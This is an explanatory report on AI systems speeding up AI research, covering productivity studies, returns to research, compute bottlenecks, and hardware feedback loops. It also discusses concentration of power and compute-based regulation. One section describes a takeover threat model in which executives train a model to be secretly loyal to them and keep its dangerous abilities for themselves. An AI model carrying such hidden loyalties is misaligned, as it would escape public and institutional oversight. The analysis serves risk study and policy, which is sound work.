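| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The results suggest that AI had begun to help, but METR considers them unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore tended to leave out the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, so the true speed-up was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran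 several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

Trials like these may become less practical as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it. Surveys are easier to run. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. These can differ because people use AI for things that are quick to make but not very important, such as an attractive dashboard for their data. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

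METR examined seven people who had given answers of 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could look at the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason to be careful with the reports of a twelvefold gain at Anthropic. In the 2025 trial, however, developers overstated their speed by a factor of only about 1.5, since they thought their tasks took about 80% of the usual time when they took 119%. An error of the same proportion would reduce a twelvefold gain to eightfold, still within Cotra's range of 4 to 9, but nobody knows whether the error at Anthropic is that small.

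One alternative is to examine the work itself. Epoch AI looked at changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three leading AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced what the models estimated to be more than 24 hours of work. This method doesn't depend on anyone's memory or enthusiasm, but it does depend on the models' estimates, and it doesn't measure whether the changes were worth making.

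## Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about 1.9 times as fast as before. This could mean that AI raised the company's pace once, or that each improvement now helps produce the next one sooner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) distinguishes these cases with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they die away. Research can become much faster even if the number never passes 1.

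The argument that self-accelerating tools shorten timelines has four premises:

1. AI does a growing share of AI research.
2. More research yields better AI.
3. Better AI does more research.
4. No other input holds the loop back.

If AI speeds up research at all, some capabilities will arrive sooner, even if the effect soon levels off. An intelligence explosion requires a much stronger feedback loop. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that the loop could compress years of progress into months or less.

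### AI's share of the work

There is strong evidence that AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Lermen (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI research will run without human involvement by the end of 2028, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a fully automated research system by 2028.

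The remaining work may be much harder to automate. Epoch AI's early 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* reviews 14 tasks that medical scientists do and rates only six as doable with abstract reasoning alone. It concludes that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too. This argument is less convincing for AI research, which involves no tissue samples or toxic chemicals, but AI researchers, like medical scientists, have to coordinate with colleagues and keep long projects on course.

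Toner and colleagues describe two ways in which people could remain essential to research. Some activities, such as devising a whole new research programme, might be hard to automate and so limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. Or people might keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research could then move very fast with people still central to it.

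Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates how quickly the share of work that only people can do is shrinking. The estimate combines the growth in AI's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. If that work is half the total today, it would fall to about 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three. In METR's data, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The estimate is limited because the spread of task lengths comes from just 96 test tasks, and real research may include many more long ones.

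### Returns to research

More research improves AI, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Economists summarise this with the *returns to research*, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles:

$$\text{efficiency} \propto (\text{total research effort})^{r}$$

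Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort per month doubles too. To double efficiency again, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one, done at twice the rate, and the time it takes changes by a factor of:

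$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

For *r* = 1.2 this is 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. For *r* = 0.7 it is 1.35, so each takes about 35% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.0 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 24 months |
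| 1.0 | 6.0 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 6.0 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 59 months |

Even the scenario in the bottom row can shorten timelines. If efficiency had been doubling once a year before AI took over, the first three doublings after that would take 25 months instead of 36, even though the loop would be slowing down throughout.

So is *r* above or below 1? Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold per year and staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these are rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so *r* is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, including two from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*:

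| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, mainly from the falling cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought, starting from computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include 1. Forethought's range runs from 0.4, at which each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, to 3.6, at which each would take 39% less time than the last.

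The data are too poor for better statistics to narrow these ranges much. Ho and Whitfill first measured research effort on language models by counting papers about language. This count misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a network design that came largely from computer vision and is now common in language models. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise *r*.

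On fixed hardware, AI might also be unable to repeat some past progress, because much of it may have depended on better data and larger training runs, according to Epoch AI. One of Tadepalli's four sources separates out the gains that don't depend on scale and finds growth of only 0.09 per year. On its own, that would put *r* at about 0.1, while Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress, a tenfold gain per year, would put it at about 2.7. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

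Kernel-writing tools can speed up training only to a point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if kernels already use 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect kernels could only double that. Growth would probably spurt, then slow once the component that is easy to improve is nearly perfect, unless AI has by then begun to improve the others.

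### More AI researchers, or better ones

The calculation with *r* treats a more efficient AI system as a larger number of identical researchers. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model therefore requires AI to improve in two ways. It must become more efficient, so that the same chips supply more research labour, and it must learn to do more kinds of research task. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work and the AI workforce doesn't grow. Each kind of improvement has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks.

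Both requirements held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 37%, only the efficiency requirement failed. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and are based on past data. AI also never takes over research completely in the model, and superhuman judgement about what to research is treated only as a gain in efficiency.

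Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the loop is at present. They multiply three effects:

loop strength = (gain in efficiency from more research) × (gain in research from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better efficiency)

Progress keeps accelerating without more staff or chips if the product is greater than 1. By one estimate, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by 15%. The figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, so the loop has roughly 60% of the strength it needs. The researchers who made the estimate call it rough, and it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are often too optimistic. But the 9% figure has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

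This result is compatible with Tadepalli's, which describes where a loop would end up if recent trends continued. A loop that is too weak today can become strong enough once AI can do more of the work. Measuring the loop inside one company might also miss amplification across the field, since Burtsev finds that when organisations share their improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is.

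The speed-up may also be limited to a fairly narrow set of capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues show that the abilities that help improve algorithms could take off without those that matter to the wider economy. Toner and colleagues add that progress in a new field will depend on how much data AI needs to learn it and how much trial and error the work involves. If they are right, a fast feedback loop would probably speed up progress in cyberattack skills, which are close to ordinary programming, more than in skills that depend on slow laboratory work.

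### The shortage of compute for experiments

The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that even millions of AI researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Among the software fields examined in Epoch AI's essay, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each at about three to four times per year. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that software progress depends on experimental compute.

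How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing compute. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can replace the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input eventually sets a limit. A common formula for the pace of research is:

$$\text{pace} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

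*K* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, and both equal 1 today. If ρ is negative, the term with *L* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out these limits:

| σ | ρ | Fastest possible pace with today's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.0 | 2 times today's |
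| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1.00 | 0 | No limit |

Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold, and progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

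Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they examined how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff. Their main model gave 2.58, meaning that labour can easily replace compute. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Such experiments become more expensive as models grow. Under that assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10, effectively zero, so extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

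These opposite answers come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. A constant error in that ratio would affect the results little, but a changing ratio could badly distort them, especially in the version with large experiments. Their work clarifies what the dispute is about but doesn't settle it.

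Forethought offers several replies to the compute objection:

- The estimates from other industries cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital. An intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten.
- Those estimates describe more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.
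- More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips.
- Researchers can learn from smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early.

The reply about running more experiments is probably the most important, because it removes the assumption that one input stays fixed. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that efficiency doesn't let anyone run more of those. Forethought responds that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years, even though the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world can now run far fewer experiments of that size. This is a good response, but total compute grew enormously over the same period, so the history can't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

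Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would start to limit progress only late in an intelligence explosion. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

Even without a hard limit, a shortage of compute can weaken the loop. Ho and Whitfill consider the case of σ = 1, where more labour can always add something. If compute accounts for about two-thirds of research output, labour accounts for only a third, and their estimates of *r* fall to a third of their former values. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63. The same cut does not apply to Forethought's estimate of 1.2, because *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* already holds experimental compute constant. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 does not account for experiments.

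Time is another input that AI can't simply multiply. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the *generation time*, the time each pass through the loop takes. In the example with *r* = 1.2, the doublings keep getting shorter, and the equation reaches infinite efficiency after 55 months. Long before that, the seventh doubling would take only three months, about as long as it now takes to train a leading model. Ord shows that capability can't become infinite this way unless the generation time itself falls rapidly towards zero. Capability could still grow faster than exponentially, since each new model could be a bigger improvement than the last, and some refinements don't require training a model from scratch.

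### Three loops

If software progress does run short of compute, AI might also help supply more. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the chip factories.

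| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance when joined to the loops above it | Room for improvement in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | n/a | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 75% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | 10⁵-fold, using energy on Earth |

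Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

AI will probably automate software research first. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies can observe their own researchers and generate the training data they need. Chip research is more varied, its experts often pass on their skills in person, and AI companies don't employ most of them. Chip production comes last because it also needs advanced robots.

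The loops that take longest to start also look the most likely to accelerate once running. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives some of the evidence for hardware. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold, so computing power doubled nearly five times for each doubling of investment. The return on research alone would be lower, since the investment also paid for equipment, and chips are now closer to their physical limits.

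A weak software loop could therefore still run away with help from hardware. Suppose *r* is 0.7 for software, so that on its own each doubling takes 35% longer. Suppose the same research effort also improves chips, but with a return of only 0.5, a tenth of the historical figure. Effective compute is the product of the two, so each doubling of effort now doubles it 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 times. Each doubling of effective compute then takes 11% less time than the last. (The example assumes that new chips arrive immediately. Manufacturing and packaging delays would make the real process much slower to get going.)

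Money also connects the loops. Cunningham and colleagues include the revenue that AI earns, which pays for more chips and data, and so for better AI. This doesn't require AI chip designers or robots, and it already happens. 80,000 Hours estimates that leading AI companies' revenue grows four- to fivefold per year and their computing power three- to fourfold. This growth can continue only while customers will pay for what the extra computing power produces.

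### Why the same evidence doesn't settle it

Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people in every field, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still behind people in some important areas. New evidence might not bring their views closer, because each camp can use its own assumptions to explain away results that don't fit.

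The share of work that Anthropic's AI systems do with little supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Someone who expects an explosion in AI progress can see a trend that will soon reach the remaining work, with each gain speeding up the next. Someone who expects a plateau can reply that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so fast progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. If AI then got stuck, the first person could blame poor software tools and expect a quick recovery. Neither view is unreasonable, because the rise so far would look the same whether or not a bottleneck lies ahead.

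80,000 Hours describes two camps that disagree about how fast AI progress will accelerate. One expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, driven mainly by software. The other expects a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven mainly by chips and robots. People in the faster camp tend to come from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, and those in the slower camp from economics. According to 80,000 Hours, Forethought's central estimate is that about three years of AI progress would happen in one year, though ten years' worth is also possible. Three years of efficiency gains at the recent rate would let the same number of chips run about 270 million AI workers instead of 10 million.

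Papers published in the autumn of 2026 still differ on whether the speed-up feeds on itself. GovAI's paper, whose authors include Pachocki, Clark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, finds preliminary evidence that the feedback loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Two weeks earlier, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was too weak to sustain itself, and Tadepalli's October estimate is almost exactly at the threshold.

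Ho and Whitfill think more modelling of the existing data will add little, and propose experiments instead. A company could randomly give some researchers larger compute budgets than others and compare what they discover. This would test the compute objection directly. The company could also check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though that would require enough chips to train a leading model.

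## Whether the advantage collects in a few hands

A feedback loop can be too weak to cause an intelligence explosion and still give one company a growing lead over the rest. People who expect this usually rely on four claims:

1. Developers use their best models internally before anyone else can.
2. The developers with the most compute gain the most from those models.
3. A lead in research speed widens the lead in capability.
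4. Rivals can't copy what they can't see.

The advantage could collect in one company, in one country, or with a few people inside a company, and any of these can happen without the others. The United States could pull far ahead of China while several American companies stayed level with each other. A company could also lose its lead over competitors while its executives came to depend less on their staff.

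There is good evidence that researchers use new models before release. Toner and colleagues describe one employee who used internal tools to make about a thousand environments for training later models, far more than he could have built himself. *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Many of those agents may have been doing small jobs, so the figure isn't equivalent to 30,000 extra researchers. Outsiders can wait a long time for a tool. When Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, its data centres had been using the tool's scheduling function for over a year, and Google didn't put the tool on general sale until July 2026.

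Compute matters because an AI workforce needs chips. GovAI estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A company with a quarter of the chips could run only a quarter as many. But compute alone doesn't decide who leads. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 25% of AI compute and Anthropic about 6%, yet Anthropic's models are among the most capable.

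### A six-month lead, one year later

Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B, and both have been improving at the same rate. A then starts to progress twice as fast, while B continues at the old rate. The table shows capability in months of progress at the old rate, counted from B's starting point.

| | A's capability | B's capability | Gap | How long ago A was at B's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
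| Start | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 months |
| After 6 months | 18 | 6 | 12 | 6 months |
| After 12 months | 30 | 12 | 18 | 9 months |
| After 24 months | 54 | 24 | 30 | 15 months |

After a year the gap has tripled, and B would need another 18 months to reach A's current level. Outsiders usually compare the release dates of similar models, so the last column is closer to what they measure. The lag in that column doesn't change for the first six months, because B is still passing levels that A reached before A sped up. A steady lag between release dates is therefore weak evidence that the gap in capability is steady.

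The doubled rate in the example matches METR's estimate for Anthropic, but METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not its rivals. If B also doubled its rate, the gap would stay at six months of progress at the old pace, which B could now cover in three months. If A progressed only 1.4 times as fast as B, the gap after a year would be about 11 months instead of 18. The gap could also grow faster than in the table. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

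The table also assumes that B learns nothing from A. If B could copy a tenth of the remaining gap each month, on top of its own research, the gap would be about nine months after a year and would never exceed ten. To hold the gap at six months, B would have to copy a sixth of it every month. So the concentration argument depends heavily on how well companies can keep their methods secret.

### What rivals can copy or buy

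AI companies have trouble keeping secrets. Researchers often move between them, and California, where many of the companies are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. Models can also leak. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Anthropic evidently thinks its knowledge would be useful to others, since it redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid "accelerat[ing] other AI developers".

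As research becomes more automated, engineers who change companies may spread less knowledge. Today they can often explain why a training method works. If AI agents had developed the method over thousands of experiments, the engineers might know only that it worked.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, give a better idea of how quickly capabilities spread. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the newest detailed comparison, puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

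The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as finding flaws in software. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The upper figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

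The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the long attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help developers with small budgets, but DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Claude model was seven months older and had not been a leader at hacking even then.

Estimates for AI in general are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, using outside data, and GovAI cites an Epoch AI estimate of four months from May 2026. These figures are a real problem for anyone who thinks the leaders have already escaped. Even so, they probably understate the lead that matters for AI research:

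- They compare released models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release, a lag of 4 to 7 months becomes 7 to 10.
- AI research involves long projects, and the long attack showed the larger lag. (AISI treats that result as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.)
- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI doesn't know whether open-weight models will match them as quickly.

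A short lag is also less reassuring if progress becomes very fast. In an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, a rival six months behind might not match the tools the leader had at the start until the explosion was half over or had already finished.

Companies can also rent some of the tools, which spreads the benefits much more widely than control over the tools. Customers such as Klarna probably start from less heavily tuned software than Google does, so access to AlphaEvolve may narrow the gap between them. But Google still controls the Gemini models that power AlphaEvolve, and a seller can weaken its product for some uses, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude's help with AI development.

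### Why a loop that needs factories spreads power

A developer that can improve AI through software alone already has most of what it needs. Forethought expects the owners of existing chips and algorithms to control a software-only explosion. It would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and most of the leading developers. If the explosion were large enough, power could end up with a single company.

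If progress also required better chips, the developer would need help from companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. ASML could refuse to deliver a machine, or TSMC could fill another customer's order first. The governments of these countries could also ask for something in return. If progress required many more factories, it would also depend on mining, construction and energy. Forethought thinks this would give a larger role to countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which can expand their industry quickly.

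Factories take years to build, which would also give rivals more time to copy the leader's software. The resulting spread of power wouldn't necessarily help democracies, though. Forethought suggests that authoritarian countries might have an advantage in a race to build factories.

Even a small national lead could matter a great deal if AI progress became fast enough. GovAI warns that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, perhaps in cyberattacks, and that rivals who feared this might strike first. But it also says that new technology still needs physical experiments and supplies of special materials, so a country with much better AI might not get much better weapons soon, and that AI could help defenders more than attackers in some fields, which would make a lead less dangerous.

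### Who has the chip design tools

A few companies dominate chip design software, led by the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and the German firm Siemens, which entered the business by buying the American firm Mentor Graphics in 2017. AI companies have begun to form closer ties with these suppliers. Nvidia bought a small stake in Synopsys for $2 billion in December 2025, nine months before Synopsys announced its agreement with OpenAI.

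Google probably comes closest to having the whole cycle inside one company. Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, AlphaEvolve helps engineers optimise TPUs, and Google trains Gemini on TPUs. In the May 2026 update from Novikov and colleagues, Jeff Dean described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". But Google depends on other companies to manufacture and package the chips. Nvidia has its own AI agents for writing kernels and hardware code, though the agent behind its fast attention kernel ran on Anthropic's Claude.

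Start-ups could make such tools available to companies without Google's resources. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to design chips with AI. When researchers like these leave a large developer, their expertise goes with them. Verkor, which built Design Conductor, is another such start-up. However, a start-up that builds its agents on another company's language model depends on that company, and it also needs ordinary design software.

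Good design software may reduce the advantage of having the best AI model. In the experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, software that converted C++ into circuits let the weaker model nearly match the stronger one on six tasks. If this holds for larger chips, a company with a slightly worse model could still compete, provided that Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens would sell it the software.

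### When a company needs fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats concentration of power inside an AI project as a separate danger from concentration between projects. According to a summary of the paper, even dictators need other people to keep them in power. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader would need fewer people to agree.

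Employees provide a similar check on the leaders of AI companies. Building a leading model currently takes many skilled people, any of whom might notice something wrong and object, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI agents did nearly all the research, a handful of executives could direct the work. They might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, or keep its most dangerous abilities for themselves. Davidson and colleagues are particularly worried about exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks.

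This danger is still some way off, because even Anthropic needs people for the most important parts of training, and those people can refuse. A small group would also need far more than a good research agent to seize a country, since armies, courts and other companies would presumably resist. But staff could lose much of their influence well before research became fully automatic, because a company that can replace most of them has less reason to listen to them.

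### Whether tracking would protect the leaders

Restricting the tools could easily make concentration worse. If a government banned the sale of AlphaEvolve, Klarna would lose access while Google went on using it to train Gemini. Limits on open-weight models would also protect the leading companies. The argument for such limits is still serious, because AISI points out that developers can't withdraw an open-weight model after release and that users can remove its safeguards. A government would have to weigh the risk of misuse against the risk of leaving the most capable AI with a few companies.

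Reporting requirements have a smaller effect, but they can still favour large companies. If reports cost a developer $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of a $500 million budget and 20% of a $10 million one. GovAI suggests applying the stronger requirements to companies whose AI systems are at the frontier of research ability or above some meaningful level of it. This would spare most start-ups and university groups.

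Disclosure could also change which companies lead. If companies had to publish how their agents speed up research, rivals would catch up sooner, but AI as a whole would probably advance faster. If only officials saw the details, rivals would learn little and the officials would gain considerable influence. GovAI wants governments to develop ways to slow AI progress if necessary, but its paper warns that badly designed methods could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. Reports on how much research AI does and how fast models improve seem safer, since they could show a growing lead without disclosing the methods behind it.

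The effect of a general slowdown on leaders and followers would depend on its design. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for the industry to improve its models more slowly, while METR was still studying the company's acceleration. In the example with two developers, a rule that halved both rates would let the gap grow from 6 months to 12 in a year, while a speed limit at the old pace would keep the gap at 6 months. A would keep its lead in either case, but B would have a much better chance of catching up under the speed limit, especially if it could copy some of A's work.

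Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing a system more widely gives more people a chance to misuse or steal it, so the recipients would need good security. Officials would also need to know that the system existed, which they might not if the company was using it only internally.

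## What monitoring compute reveals and misses

A company can keep a new AI system secret much more easily than it can hide the data centre that runs it. This is one reason most rules for advanced AI start with compute. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can attempt it. A handful of companies, led by Nvidia, design the chips, and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, so governments have few suppliers to watch.

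Compute is also easy to express as a number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use it because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities. The Commission acknowledges that the figure is an imperfect guide to capability.

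### Ways to monitor compute

The usual method is to count the operations that go into training each model and impose duties on developers whose models exceed a limit.

A government could also keep a register of chips or data centres. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report any computing cluster with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-class chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes a stricter version in which chips would confirm their location to a central registry, so a government could limit how much hardware each company owns or uses.

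A register of chip owners doesn't identify the companies that rent the chips. Identifying them would require cloud providers to check their customers' identities and report large rentals, much as banks report large transfers. The US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers in January 2024. Its November 2026 export rule addresses the same gap by restricting chip exports to the data centres.

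Finally, developers could report how they divide their compute. Chan and colleagues suggest separate figures for each of three training stages and for evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. *Inference* means running a trained model, and internal inference includes running a company's own coding and research agents.

### Counting the operations in a training run

For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate number of training operations:

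$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

*P* is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under 10²⁶. With accelerators that each have a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and run at 50% utilisation, training would take about 229 days on 10,000 accelerators or about 46 days on 50,000.

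The formula is less suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating answers. The Commission also accepts other methods, including the formula based on chips, time, peak speed and utilisation. It asks only that developers believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵, above the European limit.

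### The current limits

The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. The 2026 amendments left that number unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the AI Act as of July 27, 2026. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that the model isn't among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

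California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its limit at 10²⁶. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The example model would therefore exceed the limit if later training added just over 1% to its total. New York has also chosen 10²⁶ (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026).

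The United States has no federal compute threshold. Biden's executive order set one at 10²⁶ operations, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but President Trump has since revoked the order.

### How AI tools affect the figures

Suppose AI-written kernels raise utilisation from 50% to 60% in the example with 10,000 chips. Training now takes 191 days instead of 229, but the model still needs 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, so an official who looks only at operation counts would not see the speed-up. If the developer calculated the count from the shorter time but forgot to update the utilisation, it would report 8.3 × 10²⁵, about a sixth too low.

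If a better training method doubles algorithmic efficiency, developers can train an equally capable model with half the compute. The new model then looks less significant than the old one to a regulator that monitors compute.

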